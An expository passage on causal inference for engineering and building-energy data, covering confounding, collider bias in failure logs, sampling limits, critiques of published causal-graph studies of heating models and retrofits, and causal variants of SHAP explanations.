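Engineering data often omit maintenance habits, operators' choices and the quality of raw materials. *Observational process data analytics using causal inference* (Yang and Bequette, 2022) studies two years of records from a steel plant where solids sometimes clogged the channel that carries liquid steel. Batches with more recycled scrap clogged the channel less often, so a model trained on the records would recommend adding scrap. Steelmakers expect more scrap to cause more clogging, because it makes the steel dirtier.

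The records did not include the target temperature in each recipe. Operators add scrap to cool the steel and aluminium, which releases heat as it oxidises, to warm it. Batches with a lot of scrap therefore tended to have little aluminium, and aluminium oxide is one of the main components of the clogs. Yang and Bequette drew a graph in which the target temperature affects clogging only through scrap and aluminium. Adjusting for aluminium blocks the back-door path, even though the target is unknown. After this adjustment, the estimated effect of scrap changed from reducing clogging to increasing it.

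The new sign agrees with what steelmakers believe, but nobody has confirmed it by changing the scrap in an experiment. The result also assumes that the causal graph needs no direct arrow from steel temperature to clogging. If colder steel clogs more easily for reasons unrelated to the recipe's ingredients, adjusting for aluminium does not remove all the bias.

Ziletti's benchmark has the same limit. Even when an unrecorded raw-material property had a stronger influence, PCMCI+ and DoubleML still ranked a true direct cause first on all ten plants. But this property affects the target only through a recorded cause, so holding that cause fixed blocks the property's influence on the target. A property that also affected the target directly would be much harder to handle.

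### Records kept only for failures

A log that contains only failed machines holds a collider fixed, because failure is a common effect of many causes. Suppose a company runs 10,000 gearboxes, with these invented figures for one year:

| Lubrication and load | Gearboxes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Good, normal load | 6,400 | 64 |
| Poor, normal load | 1,600 | 320 |
| Good, overloaded | 1,600 | 320 |
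| Poor, overloaded | 400 | 160 |

Across the company, 20 per cent of gearboxes are overloaded, whether they are well or poorly lubricated. In the failure log, however, 83 per cent of the well-lubricated gearboxes were overloaded, compared with 33 per cent of the poorly lubricated ones. From the log alone, an analyst might wrongly conclude that crews neglect the machines with the lightest loads.

The log cannot show how lubrication affects failure either, since every machine in it failed. A survey of working machines could supply the missing information. If it showed that a fifth of all 10,000 gearboxes have poor lubrication, 480 of those 2,000 failed, or 24 per cent, compared with 384 of the other 8,000, or 4.8 per cent. Poor lubrication would then multiply the failure rate by five.

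### Slow sampling and poor readings

The current into a capacitor is proportional to how fast the voltage across it changes. Kennaway simulated a randomly fluctuating voltage and compared fast with slow sampling. Fast samples traced smooth curves that revealed the connection. When samples were further apart than the fluctuations lasted, they formed a shapeless cloud, and the voltage carried almost no information about the current. No later analysis could recover the link, so the only remedy is to sample faster than the process changes. Kennaway notes that sampling even faster adds nothing once the readings capture the whole fluctuation.

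Many plants store averages over fixed intervals. If a valve changes the pressure within seconds and the database keeps ten-minute averages, cause and effect fall in the same interval and their order is lost. In Ziletti's results, plain correlation ranked a consequence of the target first on 33 per cent of the simulated plants. Granger causality, which uses this order by testing whether one variable's past helps to predict another, did so on 1 per cent.

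Sensor errors also weaken adjustment, because holding a faulty reading fixed does not hold the true value fixed. When errors made up about half the variance of the readings, the share of real direct causes among the variables PCMCI+ chose fell from 79 to 47 per cent.

Ziletti then combined several difficulties, including a faint signal, strong hidden causes and causes that act only jointly. PCMCI+ ranked a direct cause first on 41 per cent of these plants, compared with 13 per cent for a random choice. On 31 per cent it returned an empty list, which at least alerts the engineer that the method found no cause. In one set of ten plants, correlation ranked a consequence first every time.

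### Weather as both confounder and mediator

Ordinary adjustment cannot handle a confounder that changes over time and is affected by earlier values of the cause. Suppose cold weather on Monday keeps snow on the ground until Tuesday, and the snow affects both Tuesday's temperature and the demand for electricity. The analyst should adjust for snow because it confounds the effect of Tuesday's temperature on demand, but snow also mediates the effect of Monday's temperature, so adjusting for it removes part of that effect.

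Jayanetti and Kalia (2026), in *Marginal Structural Models for Electricity Demand under Treatment-Confounder Feedback*, estimated how temperature affected daily demand in Ontario in 2018 and 2019. They handled the feedback with a form of inverse-probability weighting. Each day's weight is the likelihood of its temperature given earlier temperatures, divided by the likelihood given both those temperatures and the recorded weather. A day that was unusually warm for its weather therefore counts for more. If the weights work, the recorded weather no longer predicts temperature in the weighted data, as if someone had set the temperature at random. The analyst then fits demand to temperature without holding snow or cloud fixed, so the estimate includes any effect of temperature that passes through them.

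Jayanetti and Kalia first tried the method on simulated data with strong confounding. When the true effect was 8, ordinary regression gave 5.3 on average, and the best weighted method gave 7.9. In the real data, demand was lowest at about 8.1°C and rose with the square of the distance from that temperature. Regression put the rise at 9.34 megawatts per squared degree, and the best weighted method from the simulation put it at 9.80. On a day 10 degrees from 8.1°C, that means 934 or 980 extra megawatts. The 95 per cent interval around the weighted estimate runs from 6.2 to 13.4, so the correction is much smaller than the uncertainty. A simpler version of the weights moved the estimate the other way, to 8.82.

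Air density caused most of the trouble because temperature almost determines it. The two had a correlation of −0.985, so fixing density leaves about 3 per cent of the variance in temperature. No weighting could correct this lack of overlap. When Jayanetti and Kalia tried to estimate the joint effect of three days' temperatures, weighting reduced the effective sample from 727 days to between 91 and 121, and the estimates fell to between 5.2 and 8.1. They suggest leaving out air density on physical grounds.

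### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

When engineers cannot measure a suspected confounder, a sensitivity analysis shows how strong that confounder would have to be to overturn a result. Engineers also use the term for a different procedure, varying a model's inputs to see which ones matter most, as Yang and Bequette do.

Suppose 10 per cent of gearboxes with a premium oil fail in a year, compared with 20 per cent of those with ordinary oil. A sceptic suggests that the oil does nothing and that careful crews, who prevent failures in other ways, tend to buy it. If careful crews lower the failure rate by the same amount with either oil, the false difference is

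(share of careful crews with premium oil − share with ordinary oil) × reduction in failures from a careful crew

This must equal 10 percentage points for the sceptic to be right. The table shows what that would require.

| Careful crews, premium oil | Careful crews, ordinary oil | Reduction needed | Failure rates this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 12.5 points | 9% for careful crews, 21% for others |
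| 80% | 30% | 20 points | 6% for careful crews, 26% for others |
| 60% | 40% | 50 points | impossible, since careful crews would need a rate below zero |

The engineer can compare these figures with a confounder that the company did record. Suppose old gearboxes fail 8 points more often than new ones and are 20 points more common among those with ordinary oil. Age then accounts for a 1.6-point difference in failure rates between the two oils. A hidden cause as strong as age would reduce the oil's apparent benefit from 10 points to 8.4, which would not change the decision to buy it. The calculation cannot show whether such a cause exists, and several weak ones could add up to a larger effect.

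### Which assumptions can an engineer check?

Kennaway shows that recorded data may not reveal when faithfulness fails. The data from each simulated control system were faithful to some causal graph, but never to the true one, so an algorithm would return a wrong graph without any sign of trouble. An engineer can expose the problem by applying a disturbance that should change a variable. If the variable hardly moves, a controller is probably holding it steady.

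The table sorts the assumptions by the strongest check that is usually available.

| Main check | Assumption | How to check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Every needed combination occurs | Tabulate the combinations | Whether a missing one is impossible or only rare |
| Recorded data | No variable is an exact function of others | Look for variables that the others predict perfectly | How to treat near-exact relations, such as air density |
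| Recorded data | Sampling is fast enough | See whether successive readings are still related | The order of events within one interval |
| Experiment | No control loop hides an effect | Apply a known disturbance or test signal | Loops that the experiment did not disturb |
| Experiment | No hidden confounder affects the result | Randomise the cause and compare with the estimate from records | Whether the result holds at another plant |
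| Judgement | No hidden confounder, where experiments are impossible | Ask operators, then run a sensitivity analysis | Whether a strong enough cause exists |
| Judgement | The log covers the right cases | Find out who made each record, and when | Cases that nobody knew about |

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) adds the assumption that the statistical tests give correct results. More data help meet this assumption, but do not help with a hidden confounder or a biased log.

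Engineers seldom know a whole system well enough to supply all the missing judgements, but they often know parts of it. *RADICE* (Tonon, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for tracing faults in computer systems that accepts such partial knowledge. An expert can enter a few known arrows, or rank the components so that a later one can never cause a fault in an earlier one. If data flow only from component A to component B, for example, the tool rules out B as the cause of a fault in A. This rule needs care in chemical plants, because many of them pump unreacted material back to the start, so a fault in the last vessel can reach the first.

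## Did causal graphs correct the building-energy models they were applied to?

Simulation programs can calculate how almost any change to a building would affect its heating demand, so researchers can check a causal model's what-if answer by running the simulation again. In 2022 and 2023, Chen and colleagues applied causal graphs to simulated buildings and reported that the graph corrected a data-driven model that was accurate but gave wrong what-if answers. The 2022 study did correct such an error, but elementary geometry could have done the same. The 2023 study's explanation for the error does not follow from the rules for causal graphs. Real homes are a harder case because their owners decide which ones to insulate.

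### Four steps from simulations to an effect

In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed a four-step procedure for designers who want to know what a change would do:

1. Run a causal discovery algorithm on simulation data to get a graph.
2. Correct the graph by hand, using knowledge of buildings.
3. Choose a cause and an outcome, and use the graph to find which variables to hold fixed.
4. Estimate the size of the effect with a statistical model.

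The test used 1,000 EnergyPlus simulations of buildings in Munich's climate. The buildings had two to five storeys, each 3 to 4 metres high, with randomly shaped floors of 250 to 800 square metres. Insulation, airtightness, window sizes, occupancy and heat from equipment also varied.

The first step used GES, the score-based search, and most of the arrows it returned follow from geometry or physics. Storey height, number of storeys and floor area affect the volume, wall area and window area, and these affect the heating load. GES found no effect from the insulation of internal walls and floors, which makes sense because they are warm on both sides. Heat from lights is missing from the published list of causes, although it was among the simulation's inputs and should reduce the heating load just as heat from equipment does.

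Chen and colleagues chose this dataset partly because people could check its relationships by common sense. That makes it a fair test of the algorithm, but the graph therefore contained little that a designer didn't know. For example, whoever wrote the program that generated the buildings must have known how the dimensions determine the volume.

The second step needed only one edit. GES had linked wall area and window area without determining the direction, and Chen and colleagues removed the link because the window-to-wall ratio affects both. But the ratio was already in the graph, and a common cause in the graph should not leave a link between its effects. The link more likely came from the shape of the floor plan, which varied at random and was not recorded. A long, narrow building has more wall and more window than a square one with the same floor area. Alternatively, the search may have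 produced the link by fitting straight lines to areas that are products of several dimensions.

The omission of shape from the graph matters for one of the study's two worked questions, how window area affects the heating load. Chen and colleagues concluded from the graph that the designer should hold floor area, storey height, number of storeys and window-to-wall ratio fixed. Two three-storey buildings could each have floors of 300 square metres, storeys 3 metres high and windows over 30 per cent of their façades, but one could measure 15 by 20 metres and the other 10 by 30. The longer building would have 27 square metres more window and 63 square metres more solid wall. Comparing the two gives the effect of stretching the building, because the path window area ← shape → wall area → heating load remains open. A designer who enlarges the windows of a given building changes the window-to-wall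 ratio, so the relevant effect is that of the ratio.

### Raising the storeys by 20 centimetres

The other question was how much more heat a building would need if its storeys were 3.2 metres high instead of 3. The example building has three storeys of 300 square metres, windows over 30 per cent of the façade, and several features still undecided. Nothing in the graph affects storey height, so there is no back-door path to block. Volume, wall area and window area are mediators, so the analyst should let them change. Using linear regression, Chen and colleagues estimated that the extra height would add 207.28 kWh a year. They then ran 200 simulations at each height and found an average increase of 218.52 kWh, so the estimate was about 5 per cent too low.

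For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained three predictive models on the same data. The best was LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees. It accounted for 92.4 per cent of the variation in heating load (R² = 0.924), and its predictions were off by 7 per cent on average. When they used it to answer the question about storey height, they drew each undecided input independently from its full range, and the resulting range of answers was wrong.

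One of those inputs was the external wall area, which ranged from 200 to 1,800 square metres. The example building would need at least 387 square metres of solid wall, even with a circular floor plan. To have 1,800, it would have to be about two metres wide and 140 metres long. The inputs to LightGBM therefore described many buildings that would be impossible or impractical to build.

The independent draws also caused a subtler error. Wall area had the same spread at both heights, as if taller storeys needed no extra wall. This removes the part of height's effect that passes through wall area, as holding a mediator fixed does. Any other input that depends on height, such as volume, would cause the same error if drawn independently.

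Avoiding this does not require causal discovery. Raising the storeys from 3 to 3.2 metres multiplies the volume, wall area and window area by 3.2/3, whatever the floor plan. An analyst could apply this factor to a consistent building and give LightGBM both the original and the scaled version. Alternatively, the analyst could train LightGBM only on the quantities that a designer sets directly, so that it learns the total effect of height.

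Chen and colleagues report neither comparison. Their results show that a predictive model gives wrong answers when its inputs contradict each other, but not that it would do worse than the causal estimate with consistent inputs. It might do better, because extra height adds more wall to a building with more storeys, which a simple linear regression does not account for.

Chen and colleagues argue that designers may overlook such dependencies when a design is complex or outside their expertise. A graph could list everything that must change along with the storey height. Parametric design software already does much of this, because it recalculates the dependent dimensions whenever the designer changes one. A graph would add more where no formula connects the variables, such as the size of a window and how often people open it.

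### When better insulation seemed to increase heating

For the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues simulated 918 versions of an H-shaped office building, with three insulation standards and three heating systems. They then applied their four trained models to the design of Building.Lab, a four-storey building in Regensburg. Each model predicted heating energy per square metre for every combination of insulation and heating system.

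With all the inputs available, the models predicted that better insulation would reduce heating energy. Chen and colleagues then kept only the inputs that architects and engineers usually consider, such as volume, floor area, window sizes and ventilation. This left out the building's orientation, number of storeys, storey height and construction area, which is the percentage of the floor area taken up by walls, columns and other structure. The models remained accurate, but now predicted that better insulation would make little difference or even increase heating energy. When the construction area was restored, they again predicted that better insulation would reduce it.

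| Inputs besides insulation and heating system | R², decision tree | R², support vector machine | R², neural network | R², NGBoost | Predicted effect of better insulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | less heating |
| Usual design inputs | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.88 | little change, or more heating |
| Usual design inputs and construction area | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 | less heating |

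NGBoost, a tree-based model that gives a range with each prediction, also became much less certain in the second round.

Leaving out the storey height removed no information, because it equals the building's volume divided by its floor area, and the models still had both. For the Regensburg building, 6,807 cubic metres divided by 1,956 square metres gives 3.48 metres. Leaving out the number of storeys and the construction area did remove information. The number of storeys determines how much roof there is for each square metre of floor, and the construction area partly reflects the length of the outer walls.

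### Does the graph explain the reversal?

Chen and colleagues explain the reversal with a graph that they generated with GES and adjusted by hand. They argue that leaving out the construction area blocks the path insulation → construction area → heating energy and opens a biasing path from insulation through floor area and volume to heating energy.

The rules for causal graphs imply otherwise. An analyst blocks a path through a mediator by holding the mediator fixed, so leaving construction area out of the model keeps the first path open. Chen and colleagues describe construction area as a common effect of insulation and floor area, because better insulation thickens the walls and a larger building has less wall for its size. This makes it a collider on the second path, insulation → construction area ← floor area → volume → heating energy. Leaving it out keeps that path closed. Including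 it would open the path if the models did not also contain floor area and volume, which block it.

Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues write the second path with an arrow from insulation to floor area. If insulation does affect floor area, the path is part of insulation's effect, not a source of bias. The path still cannot explain why one set of inputs gave a different answer from the other two, because all three sets included floor area and volume.

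The repair also fails the back-door criterion for estimating the total effect, because construction area is an effect of insulation. Chen and colleagues say they want the direct effect, for which it can be right to hold a mediator fixed. But that would be the effect of improving insulation without thickening the walls, and adding insulation usually thickens them. They also suggest leaving out construction area, floor area and volume together, which does satisfy the criterion if nothing in the data influenced the choice of insulation.

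Restoring the construction area may have brought back the expected answer for the wrong reason. The share of floor area that outer walls take up is roughly their length times their thickness, divided by the floor area. If ordinary walls are 0.40 metres thick, well-insulated walls are 0.50 metres thick, and both take up 6 per cent of the floor area, then the ordinary building has 0.15 metres of outer wall for each square metre of floor and the well-insulated one has only 0.12.

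Among buildings with the same construction area, the better-insulated ones are also more compact, which further reduces their heat loss. A model that compares them would count savings from the building's shape as savings from insulation. Chen and colleagues tested their correction by comparing its predictions with those of the full model, which also included construction area and so could have the same bias. It would have been better to compare the predictions with nine simulations of the Regensburg design, one for each combination of insulation and heating system.

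### What the raw averages show

The raw averages in the study's appendix are simpler evidence, and they already fall as insulation improves, as expected. The simulated buildings used an average of 90.8 kWh per square metre a year under the basic insulation standard, 85.1 under the middle one and 78.0 under the Passive House standard. If Chen and colleagues drew the insulation standard independently of the other inputs, nothing confounds this comparison, and the 12.8 kWh gap between the basic and Passive House standards is an unbiased estimate of the total effect. Leaving the construction area out of a model could not bias the model's estimate of that effect either.

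The preprint describes the simulated designs only as densely sampled within their ranges, so it is unclear whether the draws were independent. The averages for the three insulation groups have a mean of 84.6, the same as the average for all buildings, so the groups were probably about equal in size. The heating systems were not equally common, since their averages and spreads in the appendix are consistent only if heat pumps heated about half of the buildings. If uneven sampling also linked insulation to another input, such as building size, even the raw averages could be misleading. A table of insulation standard against each of the other inputs would show any such link.

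In the abstract of the journal version, published in March 2024, Chen and colleagues no longer speak of proof and write more cautiously that causal analysis "significantly enhances the modeling process".

If the draws were independent, the reversal was probably an ordinary fitting error. The neural network's R² of 0.94 implies a typical error of about 12 kWh per square metre, nearly as large as the gap between the worst and best insulation standards. A model with errors of that size can easily get the direction of the effect wrong for a particular building. All four models were also trained on the same 918 simulations, so a chance pattern in them could have caused errors in more than one model.

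### Metered homes whose owners chose to insulate

In real homes, the choice of insulation usually depends on other factors. Owners of old, draughty houses have more reason to insulate, and richer owners can more easily pay for it. House age and income also affect energy use directly, so they are confounders.

*Impact of Residential Retrofits on Gas and Electricity Consumption in France* (Andral, Leduc and colleagues, 2026) used smart-meter readings from nearly 2,500 users of an app who had reported energy-saving work on their homes. The app belongs to Hello Watt, which also sells such work and carried out the study. The study matched each home with the five most similar homes whose owners had reported no work, based on location, size, age, number of occupants and other features. It also corrected the readings for the weather.

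They then used difference-in-differences. If the insulated homes went from 10,000 to 9,200 kWh a year while similar homes without the work went from 10,000 to 9,900, the estimated saving is 800 − 100 = 700 kWh a year. Any fixed difference between the groups cancels out. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the work, which may be false if, for example, people insulate because they are expecting a baby and plan to keep the house warmer.

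Andral and colleagues compared their results with a 2025 study by INSEE, the French statistics office, which identified renovated homes from subsidy requests. The table gives savings as a percentage of a home's total electricity or gas use.

| Work | Electrically heated homes, Andral and colleagues | Electrically heated homes, INSEE | Gas-heated homes, Andral and colleagues | Gas-heated homes, INSEE |
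|---|---|---|---|---|
| New windows | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Attic insulation | 5.7 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Wall insulation | 7.2 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 13.9 |
| Two or more measures | 9.2 | 4.7 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

The two studies identified renovated homes in different ways, so their agreement on single measures is reassuring. The figures for combined measures are uncertain in both, and Andral and colleagues had only 32 gas-heated homes with more than one measure.

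One result suggests that some confounding remains. Andral and colleagues also estimated the change in non-heating electricity use, based on months when people use neither heating nor air conditioning. Insulation should not affect this use, yet it fell by 3.9 per cent in homes with new attic insulation. Heating makes up about half of the electricity use in these homes, so this drop accounts for roughly 2 of the 5.7 percentage points attributed to the insulation in the table. Owners who insulate may also buy more efficient appliances or become more careful, or the method may have counted some heating on cold days in May and September as other use. None of the other measures had a significant effect on non-heating use.

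### A causal graph of English homes

*Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* estimates the savings from insulation by applying a causal graph and do-calculus to a national survey of English homes between 2015 and 2018, whereas Andral and colleagues used measurements from before and after the work. The researchers estimate that insulating the external walls of every home, compared with insulating none, would cut the gas used for space heating by an average of 2,980 kWh a year per home, or 19 per cent. Two earlier studies of English homes that used meter readings found savings of 6.9 and 10.5 per cent from filling wall cavities. The researchers attribute the difference partly to older homes with solid walls, where insulation saves more.

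Another likely reason is that the survey did not measure gas use. Its gas costs come from BREDEM, an engineering model that calculates them from the features of the home and assumes that people heat their living rooms to 21°C. Insulated walls lose less heat in this model, so the estimated saving partly reproduces an engineering assumption.

The researchers also conclude from the graph that adjusting for tenure, meaning whether the household owns or rents its home, is enough to remove confounding between wall insulation and gas use. This is right only if no feature of the building, such as its age, affects both the chance that its walls are insulated and its gas use other than through tenure. Solid walls are a plausible exception, because they lose more heat than cavity walls and cost more to insulate. The graph does make this assumption easy to find and dispute.

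The study's most striking result is that the estimated saving from insulation was 26 per cent for households that spent about 2 per cent of their income on energy, but only 3 per cent for those that spent more than 11 per cent. The researchers conclude that households under financial strain respond to insulation by heating their homes better. This may well happen, but BREDEM assumes standard heating for everyone, so the data contain no direct record of it.

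The calculation alone could also produce the pattern. The researchers define a household's energy burden as its energy costs divided by its income, so insulated and uninsulated homes with the same burden and income have the same total energy cost. Comparing them hides much of what insulation saves, even if insulation works equally well for everyone. The graph does not show this problem because the researchers replaced the arrow from gas use to gas cost with one from insulation to gas cost to avoid a loop.

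They ran three checks on the average saving:

- They reassigned insulation to homes at random 1,600 times. The estimated effect fell to about −5 kWh, as it should.
- They repeated the calculation on 1,800 random subsets of the data and got an average of −2,936 kWh, close to the full result.
- They ran a sensitivity analysis for a hidden confounder. To explain the whole result, one that made insulation 50 percentage points more likely would also have to cut gas use by 5,960 kWh a year, about 40 per cent of the average.

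The first two checks can detect a faulty program or an unstable estimate, but not confounding. The raw difference between insulated and uninsulated homes would normally pass both. The third check addresses confounding and shows that a single hidden trait would have to be very strong to account for the whole saving. But a weaker one could account for the gap between 19 per cent and the lower figures from meters.

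### Simulated retrofits with known savings

The Swiss study *Predicting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Of Building Energy Saving Retrofits* (Weber and colleagues, 2025) used more than 100,000 yearly records of houses to estimate the energy saved by retrofits. It compared several causal machine-learning methods, and those based on neural networks gave the most stable results. Nobody can observe how much energy a renovated house would have used without the work, so Weber and colleagues could check the average savings but not the estimates for individual houses.

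*Predicting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* avoids this problem by simulating 50,000 houses. Heat-loss formulas give each house's energy use before and after improvements to its windows, roof or walls, so its true saving is known. The researchers then made retrofits more likely in some houses than in others, depending on income, age and climate. On average, houses that got the full package were built in 1914, and those that got nothing were built in 1977. The table gives the average error in the estimated saving per house.

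| Method | How it estimates the saving | Average error, kWh a year | Error relative to the average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | one figure for all houses | 5,702 | 62.0% |
| S-learner | one predictive model, with the retrofit input switched on and off | 1,134 | 13.7% |
| T-learner | separate models for houses with and without the retrofit | 873 | 11.4% |
| X-learner | as the T-learner, then models the estimated saving of each house | 950 | 11.5% |
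| DoubleML | removes what the other variables predict about both retrofit and energy use, then relates what is left | 801 | 11.6% |

The researchers attribute the regression's large error to confounding, but most of it probably arose because the regression predicted the same savings for small and large houses. Savings from the full package had a standard deviation of 13,154 kWh. If they followed a bell curve, predicting the true average for every house would give an average error of about 10,500 kWh, close to the regression's 10,328 kWh.

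The S-learner is the fairer comparison, because it is an ordinary predictive model used to answer a what-if question. Its relative error was only about two percentage points higher than the specialised methods'. Its inputs included every confounder and no mediators, so the predictive and causal answers should largely agree. DoubleML's advantage also depended on the amount of data. With 1,000 houses, its error was more than twice the X-learner's, and it became the most accurate method only at 10,000. Andral and colleagues had far less data, with 79 gas-heated homes that had new wall insulation.

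The simulation leaves out hidden confounders and changes in behaviour, so the small errors in the table show how well the methods work without the main difficulties of field data. It also models old houses that receive very thick insulation, so its average saving from wall insulation is 12,696 kWh a year, compared with 1,851 kWh in the metered French homes with gas heating.

### Accuracy scores and what-if answers

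R² measures how well a model accounts for differences between buildings, but a what-if question may be about an input that explains very few of those differences. In the 2023 simulations, the averages and spreads in the appendix imply that the heating system accounts for about two thirds of the variation in heating energy, and the insulation standard for about 1 per cent. A model that ignored insulation could therefore still have an R² of about 0.99. The support vector machine had an R² of 0.87 both with all inputs and with the reduced set that produced the wrong answer, and the decision tree had an R² of 0.81 both before and after the repair.

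The effect of storey height was even smaller. An extra 218.52 kWh a year over 900 square metres is 0.24 kWh per square metre. If the building needed 30 kWh per square metre, LightGBM's average error of 7 per cent would be about 2.1 kWh per square metre, almost nine times the effect. Some of that error cancels when the model predicts the same building at two storey heights, but R² does not measure how much.

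A more useful score would measure how closely a model predicts the difference between two simulations of the same building. The engineer simulates the building, changes one setting, recalculates everything that depends on it and simulates the building again. In 2022, Chen and colleagues did this for one change, and the retrofit simulation made it possible for every house. The test requires no causal graph, and it would detect both a model that barely responds to insulation and one that receives contradictory inputs.

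Researchers cannot do such a second run in a field study, so they must look for errors indirectly. For example, the unexpected drop in non-heating electricity raised a doubt about the attic insulation that the precision of the main estimate could not have revealed.

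## Can a causal graph explain what a black-box model predicts?

Engineers who want to know why a model made a particular prediction often use SHAP, which divides the prediction among the model's inputs. Each input's share depends on what SHAP assumes about inputs whose values it leaves out. A causal graph is one way to choose that assumption, and using one can change an input's share from positive to negative. But a graph of the inputs cannot correct a model that learned a wrong relation between those inputs and the outcome.

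### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP builds on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction. The calculation reveals the inputs' values one at a time and credits each input with the resulting change in the expected prediction. That change depends on which values came earlier, so the calculation averages it over every possible order. In a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

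φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected prediction given only the values of the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four properties of this division, which no other division shares:

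- The shares add up to the whole gap.
- An input that never changes v gets nothing.
- Two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal shares.
- If a model is a weighted sum of other models, so are its shares.

The formula leaves open how to calculate v(S). A model with five inputs needs five numbers, so the inputs missing from S must be filled in somehow. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and defined v(S) as the average prediction among cases that share the values in S. Because this average is hard to compute, the paper also gave an approximation that treats the inputs as independent and averages the predictions over the missing inputs' values in the whole data set. When the inputs are correlated, the definition and the approximation can give very different shares.

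### Four ways to explain one prediction

Suppose a machine shop has a model of tool wear that takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and has learned the formula f = x2. In the records, the two inputs are always equal. Each input averages 0, but for one part both are 1. The model predicts 1 for that part and 0 on average, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

For every method, the expected prediction v is 0 given neither value, 1 given x2 alone and 1 given both. The methods can therefore differ only in v given x1 alone.

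- **Independent version.** Averaging x2 over all the records gives 0, whatever the value of x1. Adding x1 never changes the expected prediction, so the shares are (0, 1).
- **Conditional version.** Every record with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1, so the expected prediction is 1. Whichever input comes first takes all the credit, and the average over the two orders is (0.5, 0.5).
- **Causal version.** Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, replace v(S) with the expected prediction after an intervention, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. If x1 is cutting speed and x2 is tool temperature, raising the speed also raises the temperature, and the shares are (0.5, 0.5). If x1 is the brightness of the tool's glow, which temperature causes, changing the brightness with a filter leaves the temperature alone. The shares are then (0, 1).
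- **Causes-first version.** Frye and colleagues keep the conditional averages but allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. Speed then comes before temperature and takes all the credit, giving (1, 0). With glow in place of speed, temperature comes first and the shares are (0, 1).

The table adds the case in which a hidden common cause links the two inputs and neither affects the other.

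| Version | x1 causes x2 | x2 causes x1 | Hidden common cause | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Which inputs does the formula use? |
| Conditional | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | How much does each value tell us about the prediction? |
| Causal | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | How would the prediction move if someone set the real quantity and its effects followed? |
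| Causes first | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | How much does each quantity add once its causes are known? |

### A coated girder by the sea

The choice also matters for a model that has learned the right relation. A model that reproduces the rust equation for the steel girders exactly predicts (100 + 300 × S) × (1 − 0.5 × C) micrometres of lost steel, where S is 1 for a site near the sea, C is 1 for a coated girder, and each is 0 otherwise. As before, half the girders stand near the sea, and owners coat nine in ten of those and one in ten of the others. The model predicts 200 micrometres for a coated girder by the sea, and its average prediction is 157.5, so the shares must add up to 42.5.

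| Version | Expected prediction given the site | Expected prediction given the coating | Share of the site | Share of the coating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 300 | 125 | +108.75 | −66.25 |
| Conditional | 220 | 185 | +38.75 | +3.75 |
| Causal | 220 | 125 | +68.75 | −26.25 |
| Causes first | 220 | not needed | +62.50 | −20.00 |

The conditional version gives the coating a positive share, as if it increased rust, although the model's formula halves the rust on every coated girder. The share is positive because a coated girder probably stands near the sea.

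The other versions get the sign right, but none gives the effect of the paint on this girder. That effect is −200 micrometres, since the model predicts 400 for the same girder left bare. SHAP compares the girder with an average that already includes many coated girders. So even when the model and the graph are correct, a feature's share does not measure the effect of changing that feature.

Heskes and colleagues also split each causal share into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through other inputs. The site's share of +68.75 is the sum of a direct part of +108.75 and an indirect part of −40. The indirect part is negative because salty air leads owners to put protective paint on their girders. The independent version contains only direct effects.

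### Entered numbers and real quantities

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the independent version is already the causal one. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number entered into the program. Someone can enter a higher tool temperature without touching the machine, and the entered speed does not change. Intervening on some of the entered numbers therefore leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, and averaging over that distribution gives the independent version. The analyst does not need to know how speed and temperature affect each other, because the only arrows in the causal graph that matter here run from the entered numbers to the output.

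On this view, Lundberg and Lee's definition was wrong but their approximation was right. Janzing and colleagues support this with an example much like f = x2, in which an input the formula ignores receives a non-zero share. They warn that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately are making it worse.

Heskes and colleagues agree that v(S) should describe an intervention, but they want it applied to the real-world quantities rather than only to the model's inputs. Their example is a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington from the season and the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The independent version explains both predictions in the same way, mostly by temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The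 causal version also credits the season, because the season affects the weather.

Another objection, from Frye and colleagues, is that the independent version combines values that cannot occur together, such as "husband" and "never married" in one census record. It therefore relies on the model's output where the model had no training data. The impossible buildings that Chen and colleagues fed to LightGBM raised the same problem.

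Putting causes first also has a weakness, which Heskes and colleagues demonstrate with a function that works like a stairway light with two switches. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. If people set the switches independently and at random, each switch gets a share of 1/4 when the light is on. Now add an arrow of zero strength from the lower switch to the upper one, so that nothing in the system changes. The causes-first shares become 0 for the lower switch and 1/2 for the upper, while the causal shares stay at 1/4 each. An engineer who draws a doubtful arrow as a precaution could therefore change the explanation substantially.

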